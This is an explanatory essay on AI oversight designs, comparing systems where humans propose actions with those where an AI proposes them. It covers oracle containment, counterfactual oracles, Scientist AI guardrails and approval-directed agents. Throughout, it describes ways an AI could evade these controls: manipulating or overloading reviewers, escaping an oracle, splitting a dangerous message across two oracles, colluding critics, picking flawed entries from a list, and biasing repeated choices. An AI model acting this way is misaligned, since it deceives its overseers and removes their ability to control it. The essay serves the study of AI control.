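# Who should propose the actions, the human or the AI? Two designs for safe oversight compared

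## Two ways to divide the work between a person and an AI

When a person and an AI system decide together what to do, either one can propose the options for the other to judge. An engineer can draw up a repair plan and have the AI check it for mistakes, or the AI can draw up the plan and the engineer can approve it. Both arrangements count as human oversight because the person makes the final decision. But they require different work from the person and give the AI different ways to do harm, and anyone building such a system has to choose one or combine them.

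### Four jobs in one decision

A decision can be split into four jobs. Proposing means suggesting candidate actions, which are options to be judged before anyone acts on them. Evaluating means scoring, criticising or comparing the candidates. Choosing means picking one of them, or none. The last job is carrying out the choice.

Economists have divided decisions in companies in nearly the same way. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) split a decision into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation, and monitoring of the people responsible. They wanted to explain how large firms survive when their managers own little of them. They hypothesized that such firms give initiation and implementation to some people and ratification and monitoring to others, so that no manager has exclusive control of both pairs of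 steps for the same decision. A small shop doesn't need this separation, because the owner who makes the decisions also bears the losses from bad ones.

An AI system that plans deliveries bears none of the loss when a plan goes wrong, so the case for separating the proposer from the approver applies fairly well. It doesn't settle which role the AI should have. Fama and Jensen expected initiation to go to whoever holds the relevant "specific information", meaning detailed knowledge that is hard to pass on, but a person and an AI usually each hold part of it. Their ratification step also combines evaluating and choosing, which can be separated when software scores every option and a person chooses one.

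Some AI developers now track the jobs separately in their own work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on building a language model for research and engineering, analysed 769 task records from 56 participants. It distinguished who proposed a method from who selected it, and who diagnosed a difficulty from who made the revision.

### One delivery, decided twice

Suppose a refrigerated lorry has broken down with four supermarkets still to serve, and a dispatcher has ten minutes to decide what to do.

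In a human-proposes design, people supply the actions and the AI only evaluates them. The dispatcher types in three: wait for the mechanic, send the spare van to take over the load, or tell the last two shops to expect nothing until morning. The AI estimates the cost and arrival times of each and points out that the spare van has no refrigeration. The dispatcher picks one. The best plan may have been to divert another of the company's lorries, half empty and passing a few miles away, but if the dispatcher didn't think of it, the AI has no way to suggest it.

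In an AI-proposes design, the AI supplies the candidate actions and people accept or reject them. The same software searches across the whole fleet and returns a plan to divert the passing lorry, give two of its later stops to another driver and move one shop's delivery to nine in the evening. The dispatcher is now a reviewer, the person who judges what an AI proposes. The plan may be much better than anything on the dispatcher's list, but it affects three drivers and seven shops, and the reviewer has the same ten minutes to find out whether anyone will be at the last shop to unload at nine.

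The dispatcher chooses in both versions, and the same booking system can send out the orders. The two versions differ only in who does the first two jobs. In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) write that it is common in coding, writing and design for the assistant to propose and the user to accept or reject.

### Mixtures

Few real systems follow either design exactly. In one common mixture, the person sets limits and the AI looks for a plan within them. The dispatcher might specify that no chilled food may go without refrigeration, that no driver may exceed legal hours and that the fix may cost at most £300. Eric Drexler's "open agency" model is partly based on this idea. In it, people give planning models their goals as prompts, which can include budget limits and sketches or precedents for the kind of plan they want. Setting such limits rules out many bad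 plans with little effort. However, the AI is still the only one proposing plans, and it can propose one that breaks a limit nobody thought to write down.

A person can also draft first, with the AI adding options afterwards. David Woods, an engineer at Westinghouse, considered a similar design in the era of expert systems. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods suggested that users who have to catch a machine's bad answers might work out their own answer first and then compare the two. But Woods noted that this has the person and the machine doing the same work, and that a pair with different strengths might be more reliable. This objection is weaker when the AI's task is to add what the person's list lacks, because the AI then isn't repeating the person's work. Woods preferred machine advisers that criticise the human's plan, for example by warning of an unmet precondition or a side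 effect. Researchers had already built a few of these human-proposes systems by 1983, including one that critiqued physicians' management plans.

A third mixture divides the work between AIs. In Drexler's scheme, some models generate competing plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out small steps on a fixed budget. Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, has humans choose among the plans, with AI systems advising them on problems and trade-offs. This is still an AI-proposes design, but the person has help evaluating the proposals. The value of this help depends on whether the critics would catch what the proposers get wrong or hide. To counter the danger of collusion, Drexler proposes setting differently trained proposers, critics and monitors against one another. The scheme explicitly leaves open what fills each role, so one large model could in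 principle fill them all, but the critic would then lose most of the independence that makes it useful.

### The older scales

Engineers began classifying these arrangements long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and produced a ten-level scale of automation that people still use. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated it in 2000 as follows:

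1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
7. It acts, then informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

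From level 2 upward, the computer supplies the options. The levels differ in how many options the person sees and how much say the person has over them. No level has the person propose and the computer criticise, so the best-known scale in the field omits the human-proposes design.

Research has also concentrated on designs in which the AI proposes the actions. *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance* (2025) applied the ten levels to data-exploration software in which both the user and the program can take the next step. Of the 36 papers it covers, 20 describe systems that offer the user a few options. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers experiments with AI that gives reasons for its output. In many of them, users only had to agree or disagree with a recommendation, which the survey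 places at level 4. There is therefore probably more evidence on designs in which the AI proposes than on those in which the human does.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber came closer to separating the jobs. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), they described ten levels of automation, which assign four functions to a person, a computer or both. Monitoring is scanning displays to see what state the system is in, generating is coming up with options or strategies, selecting is deciding on one, and implementing is carrying it out. They were thinking of air traffic control, piloting, manufacturing and remotely operated machinery. The table below follows the version in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997), which also reports an experiment on all ten levels.

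| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
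| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Person | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Level 7, the "rigid system", is the pure AI-proposes design, since the computer writes the options and the person may only pick among them. At levels 4 and 5, both contribute options. At levels 2 and 3, the person proposes all the options and the computer helps carry out the actions. The table counts evaluating as part of selecting instead of giving it a separate column, so it has no row for the human-proposes design either.

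The gap showed up when Kaber's team tried to apply the table to an airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. *Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (1999), the team's report to NASA, found that the autopilot's existing modes mostly helped pilots carry out control actions. To model the higher levels, the team had to imagine an expert system for flight planning that could generate plans, evaluate the safety and efficiency of plans "including plans generated by pilots", and decide on the best of several. A system that could only evaluate plans would be the evaluator in a human-proposes design.

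*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy for AI agents, which are systems that take actions through software tools. Each level is named for the user's role. An operator does the long-term planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans jointly with the agent. A consultant comments on a plan the agent has drafted, an approver steps in only when the agent is blocked or wants to do something consequential, and an observer can only switch it off. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent can still work for an operator.

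### Three tests

The first of three things to compare is manipulation, meaning output chosen for its effect on the judge rather than for its truth or merit. An AI that only evaluates can skew its scores, but the most harm it can do is get the dispatcher to choose the worst option they wrote down. (The best-known attempt to use this kind of restriction is the oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.) An AI that proposes the options controls their content and usually their descriptions too, so it could put its preferred plan beside two poor ones.

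Coverage is the share of the good options that get proposed. The dispatcher's three ideas covered little of what the fleet could do. Software can search far more widely, but only over what its data describe, and a shop manager's willingness to stay late may not be included. It's also unclear how an AI's answer affects the person's own search. Woods noted that operators under pressure tend to stop considering alternatives too early, and asked whether a machine offering its own solution would broaden their thinking or make this tendency worse.

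The remaining test is how well the judge performs under load. Load can come from the difficulty of a single request or from the number of requests. A large number produces approval fatigue, in which a reviewer scrutinizes requests less as they answer more of them. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating an industrial process may increase the problems with its human operator. Kaber and Endsley consider people badly suited to being a "passive information processor", someone who watches another controller's actions and agrees or disagrees with them. A human-proposes design also puts load on the person, because inventing options in ten minutes is hard, but the person at least understands the options on the list.

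A design can pass one of these tests and fail another because the same feature often drives both results. Zhu and colleagues have a simple model of the conflict between finding better options and being able to check them. In their model the probability that a user accepts a proposal is

P(accept) = σ(κ[ΔV − ρ·g(d)])

Here ΔV is how much better the proposal is than the present state in the user's eyes, and d is how far it departs from that state. The function g gives the burden of checking a proposal at that distance, ρ sets how heavily the burden counts, and κ sets how decisively the user responds to the gain minus the weighted burden. The logistic function σ turns the result into a probability. In the paper's example, κ = 1, ρ = 0.5, the burden equals the square of the distance, and the gain equals the distance. With those values, a proposal at distance 1 has a 62% chance of acceptance.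 A proposal at distance 3 offers three times the gain but has an 18% chance. So a wider search can find better plans that the user is less likely to accept because they are harder to check.

The model optimistically assumes that a user who can't check a proposal leans towards refusing it. A tired reviewer may approve it instead, which is over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Overloading the reviewer then also makes manipulation easier, because a proposal that nobody can check only has to look good to be approved. Restricting the AI to the person's own list removes much of this risk, but it also excludes every good option that the person didn't think of.

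### What the right to decide leaves open

In nearly all of these designs, the person is allowed to say no. That does not necessarily put the person in control, so the choice of who proposes the actions may matter for more than convenience.

Woods gave an early reason to doubt it. Woods imagined a typical expert system of the time, in which the user entered data and received a solution. The user formally had full authority, but in practice could only accept or override the solution, and was still wholly responsible for the outcome. Woods called this a responsibility/authority double-bind. Some users would escape it by always rejecting the machine's solution, finding reasons to call the machine unreliable as they went. Others would never override it because the consequences of overriding wrongly were too serious, so neither group would be judging the solutions.

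Even a diligent reviewer can choose only among the proposals they are given. The influence this gives the proposer is called proposal power, and its size depends on the fallback, which is what happens if the reviewer rejects every proposal. If rejecting the rerouting plan means that a lorry-load of food spoils by the roadside, the dispatcher will accept almost any plan that is better than that, even one much worse than the best available.

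When the person only approves actions, the AI also makes many choices before the person hears of them. Feng and colleagues follow one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, through all five of their levels. With the user as approver, the agent picks the datasets itself and comes back only to get an access key for an analysis tool and, before writing up, to confirm a casual, bullet-pointed format. With the user as consultant, the agent might instead ask what the user wants from the report. The user can reject the bullet points in either case, but in the second the agent starts from what the user wants. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with its user's, might gradually persuade a disengaged approver to approve riskier actions.

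Having the person propose the actions doesn't entirely remove this kind of influence. A dispatcher who always takes the option with the highest score is in effect letting the evaluator choose. The scores can also mislead unintentionally. Woods pointed out that the confidence values in expert systems often supported only a ranking, but the display presented them as measurements. A user could therefore read a score of 0.8 as twice as likely as 0.4, when the scores showed only which option ranked higher.

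## Theory: an AI that may only choose from answers people have written

Research on oracles, AIs that can only answer questions, considers systems that might mislead people on purpose, rather than by accident as a badly labelled score does. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable challenges even with this narrow approach. People ask questions in order to act on the answers, so a capable oracle with no other connection to the world could still bribe, threaten or charm whoever reads its output, or give advice whose side effects eventually led to its release.

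Nobody knows how easily an oracle could talk its supervisor into letting it out. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal role-plays in which one person played the oracle and tried to do this, and succeeded surprisingly often. Games between two humans are weak evidence about any AI. But if the danger lies in what the answers contain, people could write the answers themselves and let the oracle only choose among them. This is the strictest version of the human-proposes design, and Armstrong and O'Rourke turned it into a formal model.

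### A list with the dangerous answer left off

The model is a small decision process, which lists the possible situations, the moves available in each, and the reward each move leads to. The oracle starts just after someone has asked a question, and its only move is to pick an output. Almost every output ends the episode with an ordinary reward. At least one output, called e, somehow leads to the oracle's escape, which carries the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks e. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't say what e would look like, but they assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle that can find it. They argue that a design that is safe under such pessimistic assumptions should also be safe with weaker systems.

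Their low-bandwidth oracle makes one change to this picture. People draw up a list L of permitted answers and leave e off it. The oracle's best remaining move is whichever answer on L earns the most reward, so the designers now need a reward that tracks usefulness. In one example L is a list of companies, and the question is whose shares will perform best over the next week. The reward for answer o is

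R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the place in which the chosen company finishes. With 32 companies, naming the winner earns 1, naming the runner-up earns 30/31 (about 0.97), and naming the company that comes last earns 0.

People can build L in two ways. They can write out each answer, which in the extreme case means just "yes" and "no", or they can estimate K, the length of the shortest message that could do harm, and permit every shorter message. The advantage of the length limit is that it permits answers nobody thought of. But nobody has read those answers either, and estimating K means guessing how persuasive an AI could be when it may be much cleverer than the person guessing.

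Even with e off the list, the oracle's reward must cover only one episode, so that possible gains from later questions don't affect its present answer. Otherwise it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together lead to its escape.

The choice of question matters too, because people read the answer before the outcome is known, and reading it may change the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke want questions that are "top answer preserving". They add a blank answer, ∅, to the list and require that

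argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)]

with both sides ranging over the answers o′ in L. In words, the answer that would have been best had the oracle stayed silent must still be the best one when it speaks.

Suppose company A's shares would rise 4% next week and company B's 3% if the oracle said nothing, and that investors bid up whichever company it names. If being named adds half a percentage point, naming B raises its shares by only 3.5%, still less than A's 4%, so only naming A earns the reward. If being named adds two points, naming A makes its shares rise 6% against B's 3%, and naming B makes its shares rise 5% against A's 4%. Either answer then earns the reward, so the oracle is deciding the result instead of predicting it.

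Some questions have no obvious right answer even afterwards. If a funder asks the oracle which of several research projects is most likely to succeed and then funds only that one, there is no other project's result to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding another project picked at random from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice did. The project that will do best beats a randomly picked one by the largest margin on average, so this reward encourages the oracle to choose it. The drawback is that the funder must pay for a second and probably worse project every time.

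The method allows the comparison to be entirely subjective, which makes it very flexible. But it also means the oracle does best by choosing the project the judges will like most, and a project can be good at impressing judges. Approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate highest, have the same problem. Because the oracle can only choose from a list, it can't write a sales pitch itself, but it could still choose a project because the project's staff will write a persuasive one.

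### Counting influence in bits

The name "low-bandwidth" refers to how much information an oracle can convey, measured in bits. One bit is the information in a choice between two options. A choice from 32 answers carries log₂ 32 = 5 bits, and two such choices carry 10 bits, enough to pick out any one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations.

Armstrong and O'Rourke use these numbers to show how the design can fail. Suppose people are confident that no 5-bit message is dangerous, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is fine if they can check the first half and settle its reward before running the second oracle. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would collect the reward for escaping once somebody read it.

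A lock with two dials of 32 positions each shows the difference. If the first dial clicks when it is right, a person can check the oracle's first answer before asking for the second. If nothing happens until both dials are right, the person has to accept 10 bits from the oracle before checking any of them.

Answers that are each safe alone may be unsafe together, and checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. At a minute each, someone could review 32 answers in about half an hour, but the 1,024 pairs would take 17 hours and the 32,768 sequences of three would take 546 hours. Nobody running a busy depot has time for that, so in practice safety over many decisions depends on the one-episode reward.

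Counting bits also helps to compare evaluators. The dispatcher with a broken-down lorry had written down three options. An AI that names the best one sends log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Ranking all three takes about 2.6 bits. Scoring each from 0 to 100 allows 101³ combinations, roughly a million, or about 20 bits. A 140-character comment typed with 32 symbols could carry up to 700 bits. An AI that can write "the spare van has no refrigeration" is therefore far from a low-bandwidth oracle, even though it only evaluates. That comment is probably the most useful thing it could offer the dispatcher, but the list is meant to rule out free text.

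The count sets an upper limit on how precisely an oracle can steer, but it doesn't measure the stakes. A single bit is a great deal of influence if the question is whether to launch a missile.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, leaves the answers unrestricted and changes the incentive. After the oracle answers, there is a small chance of a random event called an erasure. If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets zero reward, its episode ends, and people read the answer afterwards. If an erasure occurs, nobody ever reads the answer. Instead, an automatic system waits for the actual outcome, compares it with the prediction, and rewards the oracle accordingly.

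The oracle can therefore earn a reward only when no one reads its answer. Manipulating people can't increase its reward, because the reward is fixed at zero if they read the answer, and an unread answer can't influence them. This assumes that the oracle can't manipulate the automatic system.

The reward has to favour honest estimates, so it uses a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the true average of the quantity. For a quantity F and a prediction o, one such rule is −(F − o)². Its expected value is −Var(F) − (E[F] − o)². The oracle can't affect the first term, so it does best by making the second one zero. Because only erased episodes count, the oracle reports E[F | erasure], the average value of F when nobody sees the prediction.

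Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the effect on accuracy with 26 fictional companies. With no public prediction, the profit of company i is 26 − i, so the first makes 25 and the last makes nothing. When the prediction is public, investors and customers react to it, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If the oracle publicly predicts 6 for a company that would have made 6, the company makes 7.8. They trained a small neural network only on the erased episodes. Its error in those episodes fell to zero, but its error on public predictions didn't, because it was predicting the profits companies would make if its predictions were not public.

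Rewarding an oracle for being right in public would be worse in some ways than accepting the public error, because the reward would favor predictions that make themselves true. For the company that would have made 6, that prediction is 10.5, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. It would be accurate and would have raised the company's profit by 75%. The experiment only illustrates this difference between targets. It can't test what a scheming superintelligence would do, because it uses a network with one hidden layer that learns 26 numbers.

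The design also has practical drawbacks. The reward system must be able to score the answer, so "will this treatment work?" is a useful question only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure, without ever seeing the prediction. They also can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, builds a counterfactual oracle within a wider family of designs, in which a system works out the best action for a deliberately altered model of the world and then takes that action in the real one.

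The list and the erasure protect against different failures. If e is left off the list, the oracle can't give that answer, no matter what it is trying to achieve. The erasure works only if the oracle is trying to maximise the reward its designers specified, and training might produce a system with some other aim. But the counterfactual oracle can give long answers that nobody anticipated, which an oracle restricted to a written list can't.

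### Who checks the list, and what it leaves out

Certifying a list of company names is trivial, but certifying plans of action is hard, because each plan has to be safe even when the AI choosing it understands the consequences much better than the person who wrote it. The dispatcher, for example, listed the unrefrigerated van in good faith. An AI with bad aims could recognise a harmful plan that a person had listed by mistake and choose it, without having to invent one.

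Suppose each entry has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw that its author missed, independently of the others. Someone choosing at random from 32 entries will pick a flawed one 1% of the time. A hostile AI that can spot the flaws will find at least one on 27% of lists (1 − 0.99³²). With 1,024 entries, it will almost always find one. Lengthening the list to improve coverage therefore also gives a hostile AI more flawed entries to choose from. Quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options in a trusted set, are one attempt to limit this risk.

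The model also treats escape as the only harm. An oracle could choose only from the list and still favour some options for its own reasons or someone else's. Suppose a haulage firm asks an AI every week which of three reputable garages should service its lorries. No single answer would look wrong, but a slight bias repeated for a year could send nearly all the work to one garage. The random-comparison trick would detect a garage that did noticeably worse than its rivals, but not one that did equally well and charged the same.

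Self-fulfilling answers are harder to rule out than the definition suggests. To know that a question is top answer preserving, the person asking has to judge, before hearing the answer, how strongly announcing it would affect the outcome. That seems manageable for the weather, but for share prices, elections or bank runs it may be about as difficult as answering the original question.

The most obvious drawback is that the list can leave out good answers nobody has thought of. A list of existing drugs, for example, can't include one that hasn't been invented. A chemist could generate millions of molecules by computer and let the oracle pick, which would restore much of what the list lacked, but then nobody would have vetted the entries. For some questions, people can get around this by breaking the problem into small steps that they can check. For the others, the loss depends on how many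 good options people miss, which experiments can measure.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that containment might be unnecessary. In "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" (2012), Karnofsky distinguished AI agents from AI tools and used Google Maps as the main example of a tool. An agent calculates which action would best achieve some goal and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but displays the result, along with the reasoning and some alternatives, for a person to use or ignore. Google Maps doesn't pursue a goal of its own, so it doesn't need to be contained. Karnofsky expected that much more powerful software could work the same way.

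Karnofsky's proposal restricts a different job than the low-bandwidth oracle does. His tool can write a plan but not carry it out. Google Maps, for example, searches a huge number of routes and shows the driver a few, so it proposes and the driver reviews. Coverage stays high, but the driver has all the problems of judging someone else's proposals. Those problems are mild with Google Maps because a bad route usually does little harm and is soon obvious, which might not hold for a tool that recommended, say, changes to a power grid.

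Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI risk, doubted that a system could be intelligent without having a goal. According to the wiki article *Oracle AI*, he argued that very few possible beliefs are correct, so a system that ends up with the correct ones must have some method of selecting them, and that method is an optimisation process with a goal. This seems right, but selecting for correct beliefs is a much narrower goal than wanting the world to be a certain way, and the argument doesn't show that the narrow goal produces the broad one.

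The writer Gwern Branwen made a more practical objection in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016). Gwern argued that even if tools are safer, people will be under pressure to turn them into agents. Part of the pressure is commercial, since a firm that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that doesn't. The rest comes from the fact that a system improves faster if it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and what to compute next, and making those choices is already a kind of acting.

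The commercial half of this prediction has held up well. LawZero, a non-profit research organisation that objects to the trend, describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on building generalist agents. But Gwern's argument is about what people will choose to build, and doesn't show that a capable tool is impossible. The argument applies even more strongly to the low-bandwidth oracle, because a person has to write and vet a list of answers before every question.

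### Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop an AI that understands the world but has no goals of its own. He and his colleagues had described the idea that February in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would estimate probabilities, and one use would be as a guardrail on another AI. It would estimate the probability of harm from each action the other AI proposed, and raise a warning if that probability crossed a threshold or if harm was plausible under any reasonable reading of the safety rules. The warning could then block the action.

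In a software example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a patch. The Scientist AI predicts the benefits, the harms and how uncertain they are. A separate software layer then compares these predictions with preset limits and decides whether to allow the patch.

In this role the Scientist AI only evaluates actions, and the decision to allow or block carries a single bit. But the candidate actions come from another AI, so people lose the protection of having written the options themselves. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* goes further and includes a generator of ideas in the system itself, supervised by a neutral estimator. This design gives up the strictest part of the oracle proposals to cover more options, and its safety depends almost entirely on the estimator being honest.

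*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that it would be. The paper's Predictor takes a statement, such as "it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. Two features of its training are meant to keep it from acquiring aims.

- Most training text goes in as a record of who said what. "Red is the best colour" becomes "someone wrote that red is the best colour". The plain factual form is kept for measurements, proofs, the results of running code, and hypotheses whose truth the Predictor must estimate. The Predictor should then learn to explain why people write things, including threats and lies, without learning to write them itself.
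- The training signal never depends on what happens after someone uses a prediction. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains the temptation it should remove with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the match to be proved right.

The second feature has the same purpose as the erasure in the counterfactual oracle. The main difference is that Bengio and colleagues hope to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that an oracle would escape if it benefited from doing so. They therefore made escape unavailable or unrewarding.

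The Predictor also checks its own answers before they go out. The designers specify a harmful event H. The surrounding software, called the Scaffold, asks the Predictor how likely H is if it releases the answer, and how likely if it withholds it. The comparison uses log-odds, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

increase in risk = logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold)

If the increase reaches a threshold α, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it. If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase would be about 3.7.

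The fallback here is to withhold an answer, on the assumption that this is the cautious choice. That assumption is reasonable for questions about toxins, but less so for a lorry full of food by the roadside. Bengio and colleagues say that settings where abstaining is risky need separate analysis.

They handle self-fulfilling predictions differently from Armstrong and O'Rourke, by letting the Predictor take the effects of its own answer into account. Suppose that publishing a 70% chance that a bank will fail would start a run that made 70% about right, while publishing 2% would calm depositors and make 2% about right. The Scaffold then chooses between the two predictions by written criteria, such as preferring the one with the lower risk of harm. This choice still steers the outcome, but it is made in code that people can read and audit.

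Here too, answers that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. Suppose α is 0.2 and each release raises the log-odds of H by 0.1, which would take a 1% risk to about 1.1%. Every release passes, but if the increases add up, fifty of them take the risk from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that many acceptable releases could combine in this way, so their safety argument needs a further condition on the whole sequence, which a developer has to check or assume. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, but that requires knowing how the separate risks combine.

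Their main theorem concerns a different danger, that training happens to produce a Predictor that systematically underestimates harm. It states that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when randomly initialised Predictors are grouped by how well they score on the training objective. C is the most that training can multiply that share. The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether R and C are small.

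Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that could do severe harm only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The errors might not be independent, since a single blind spot, such as failing to notice slow persuasion, could produce all 10,000. Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous Predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove that R is small.

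The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, or honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a separate problem with the guardrail role. It argues that a filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt to a more powerful AI, and that if the filter has to be equally intelligent, it is unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI at all.

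### What exists so far

Software that picks from a fixed list is very common (a spam filter, for example, picks from two answers), but the oracle designs have barely been tested. The only experiment in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper, a small network that predicts company profits, tests the counterfactual design. They describe no trial of the low-bandwidth oracle, and nobody could have tested either design with the arbitrarily intelligent system assumed in the arguments.

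Scientist AI has much more funding. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany would provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. The technical work is still at an early stage. One step must turn raw text into records of who said what. Bengio and colleagues specify what this step must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it, and they list testing it as future work. An experimental paper on LawZero's research page tested whether existing Llama, Olmo and Qwen models can detect interference with their internal activity.

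According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic article from November 2026, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. These will first monitor other companies' systems, such as Claude and Gemini, and block actions that look too risky.

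## Theory and training experiments: an AI that proposes actions and is rated on them

If people write the list of possible actions, the AI is limited to what they have already thought of. Alternatively, the AI can consider any action it can come up with, and a person approves or rejects it. The risk is that the AI becomes better at getting approval than at proposing actions that deserve it.

### Doing what the overseer would approve of

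Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the standard method of training AI on human ratings, described an agent of this kind in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, he calls the agent Arthur and its overseer Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length", then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Approval here means the rating Hugh would give, and most of the time Arthur wouldn't ask him for it.

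If Arthur played chess, it would choose the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when it could see better ones. An action has to look good to both of them, so Christiano says the quality of the decisions can't exceed "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". This rules out some good actions, but fewer than a written list does, because people can recognise many good ideas they would never have had.

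Christiano gives several reasons why Hugh would want such an agent anyway. Hugh only takes part in an imaginary rating process, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. The imaginary Hugh can also spend hours on each decision, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can rate small internal steps, such as which lines of play to examine, and a system built from many well-chosen steps may play much better than he does. Arthur can also help Hugh become a better overseer for the next, more capable Arthur. In theory, this solves the problem of the reviewer's workload, since an imaginary reviewer never gets tired. But Arthur has to learn what Hugh would say, and the obvious source for that is ratings by real people in a hurry.

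Christiano also expects this design's failures to be mild. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does sloppy work and somebody notices. If Arthur is cleverer than Hugh expected, some of its intelligence is wasted. By contrast, an AI given slightly the wrong goal may pursue it hard and have a reason to hide the mistake. Arbital's *Act based agents*, also by Christiano, adds that an AI needs only "the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user wouldn't approve of being killed.

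This seems right for obvious harms. It is less reassuring about harms that are hard to see, because an AI that understands humans only vaguely can also guess that they like flattery.

### How to rate a risky action

Christiano uses the example of a bridge to show that the way Hugh rates actions affects the risks Arthur takes. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse if Arthur drives across, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01. Arthur therefore crosses, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a few minutes.

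Christiano offers two remedies and recommends using both. Hugh can rate the decision by what Arthur knew when making it, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He can also make the ratings reflect the stakes, with a very low rating for a collapse and a small deduction for unnecessary caution. For example, if a safe crossing gets 1, a collapse gets 0 and the detour gets 0.995 whether or not the bridge is safe, the detour is better than the 0.99 that Arthur expects from crossing.

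The second remedy requires a sense of proportion. The first requires Hugh to find out what Arthur knew, which is much harder.

### When the AI knows more than its judge

Hugh may rate an action highly because he has misunderstood it. Christiano accepts that an agent maximising approval might find and take such actions. The more actions it considers, the more likely it is that the top-rated one is rated highly by mistake. Christiano proposes that Arthur also choose its internal steps by Hugh's approval. Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for actions that fool him, so Arthur wouldn't run one. This works if Hugh can tell what each internal step is for. If he can't, he will make the same kind of mistake about the internal steps, and there are far more of those to judge than there are actions.

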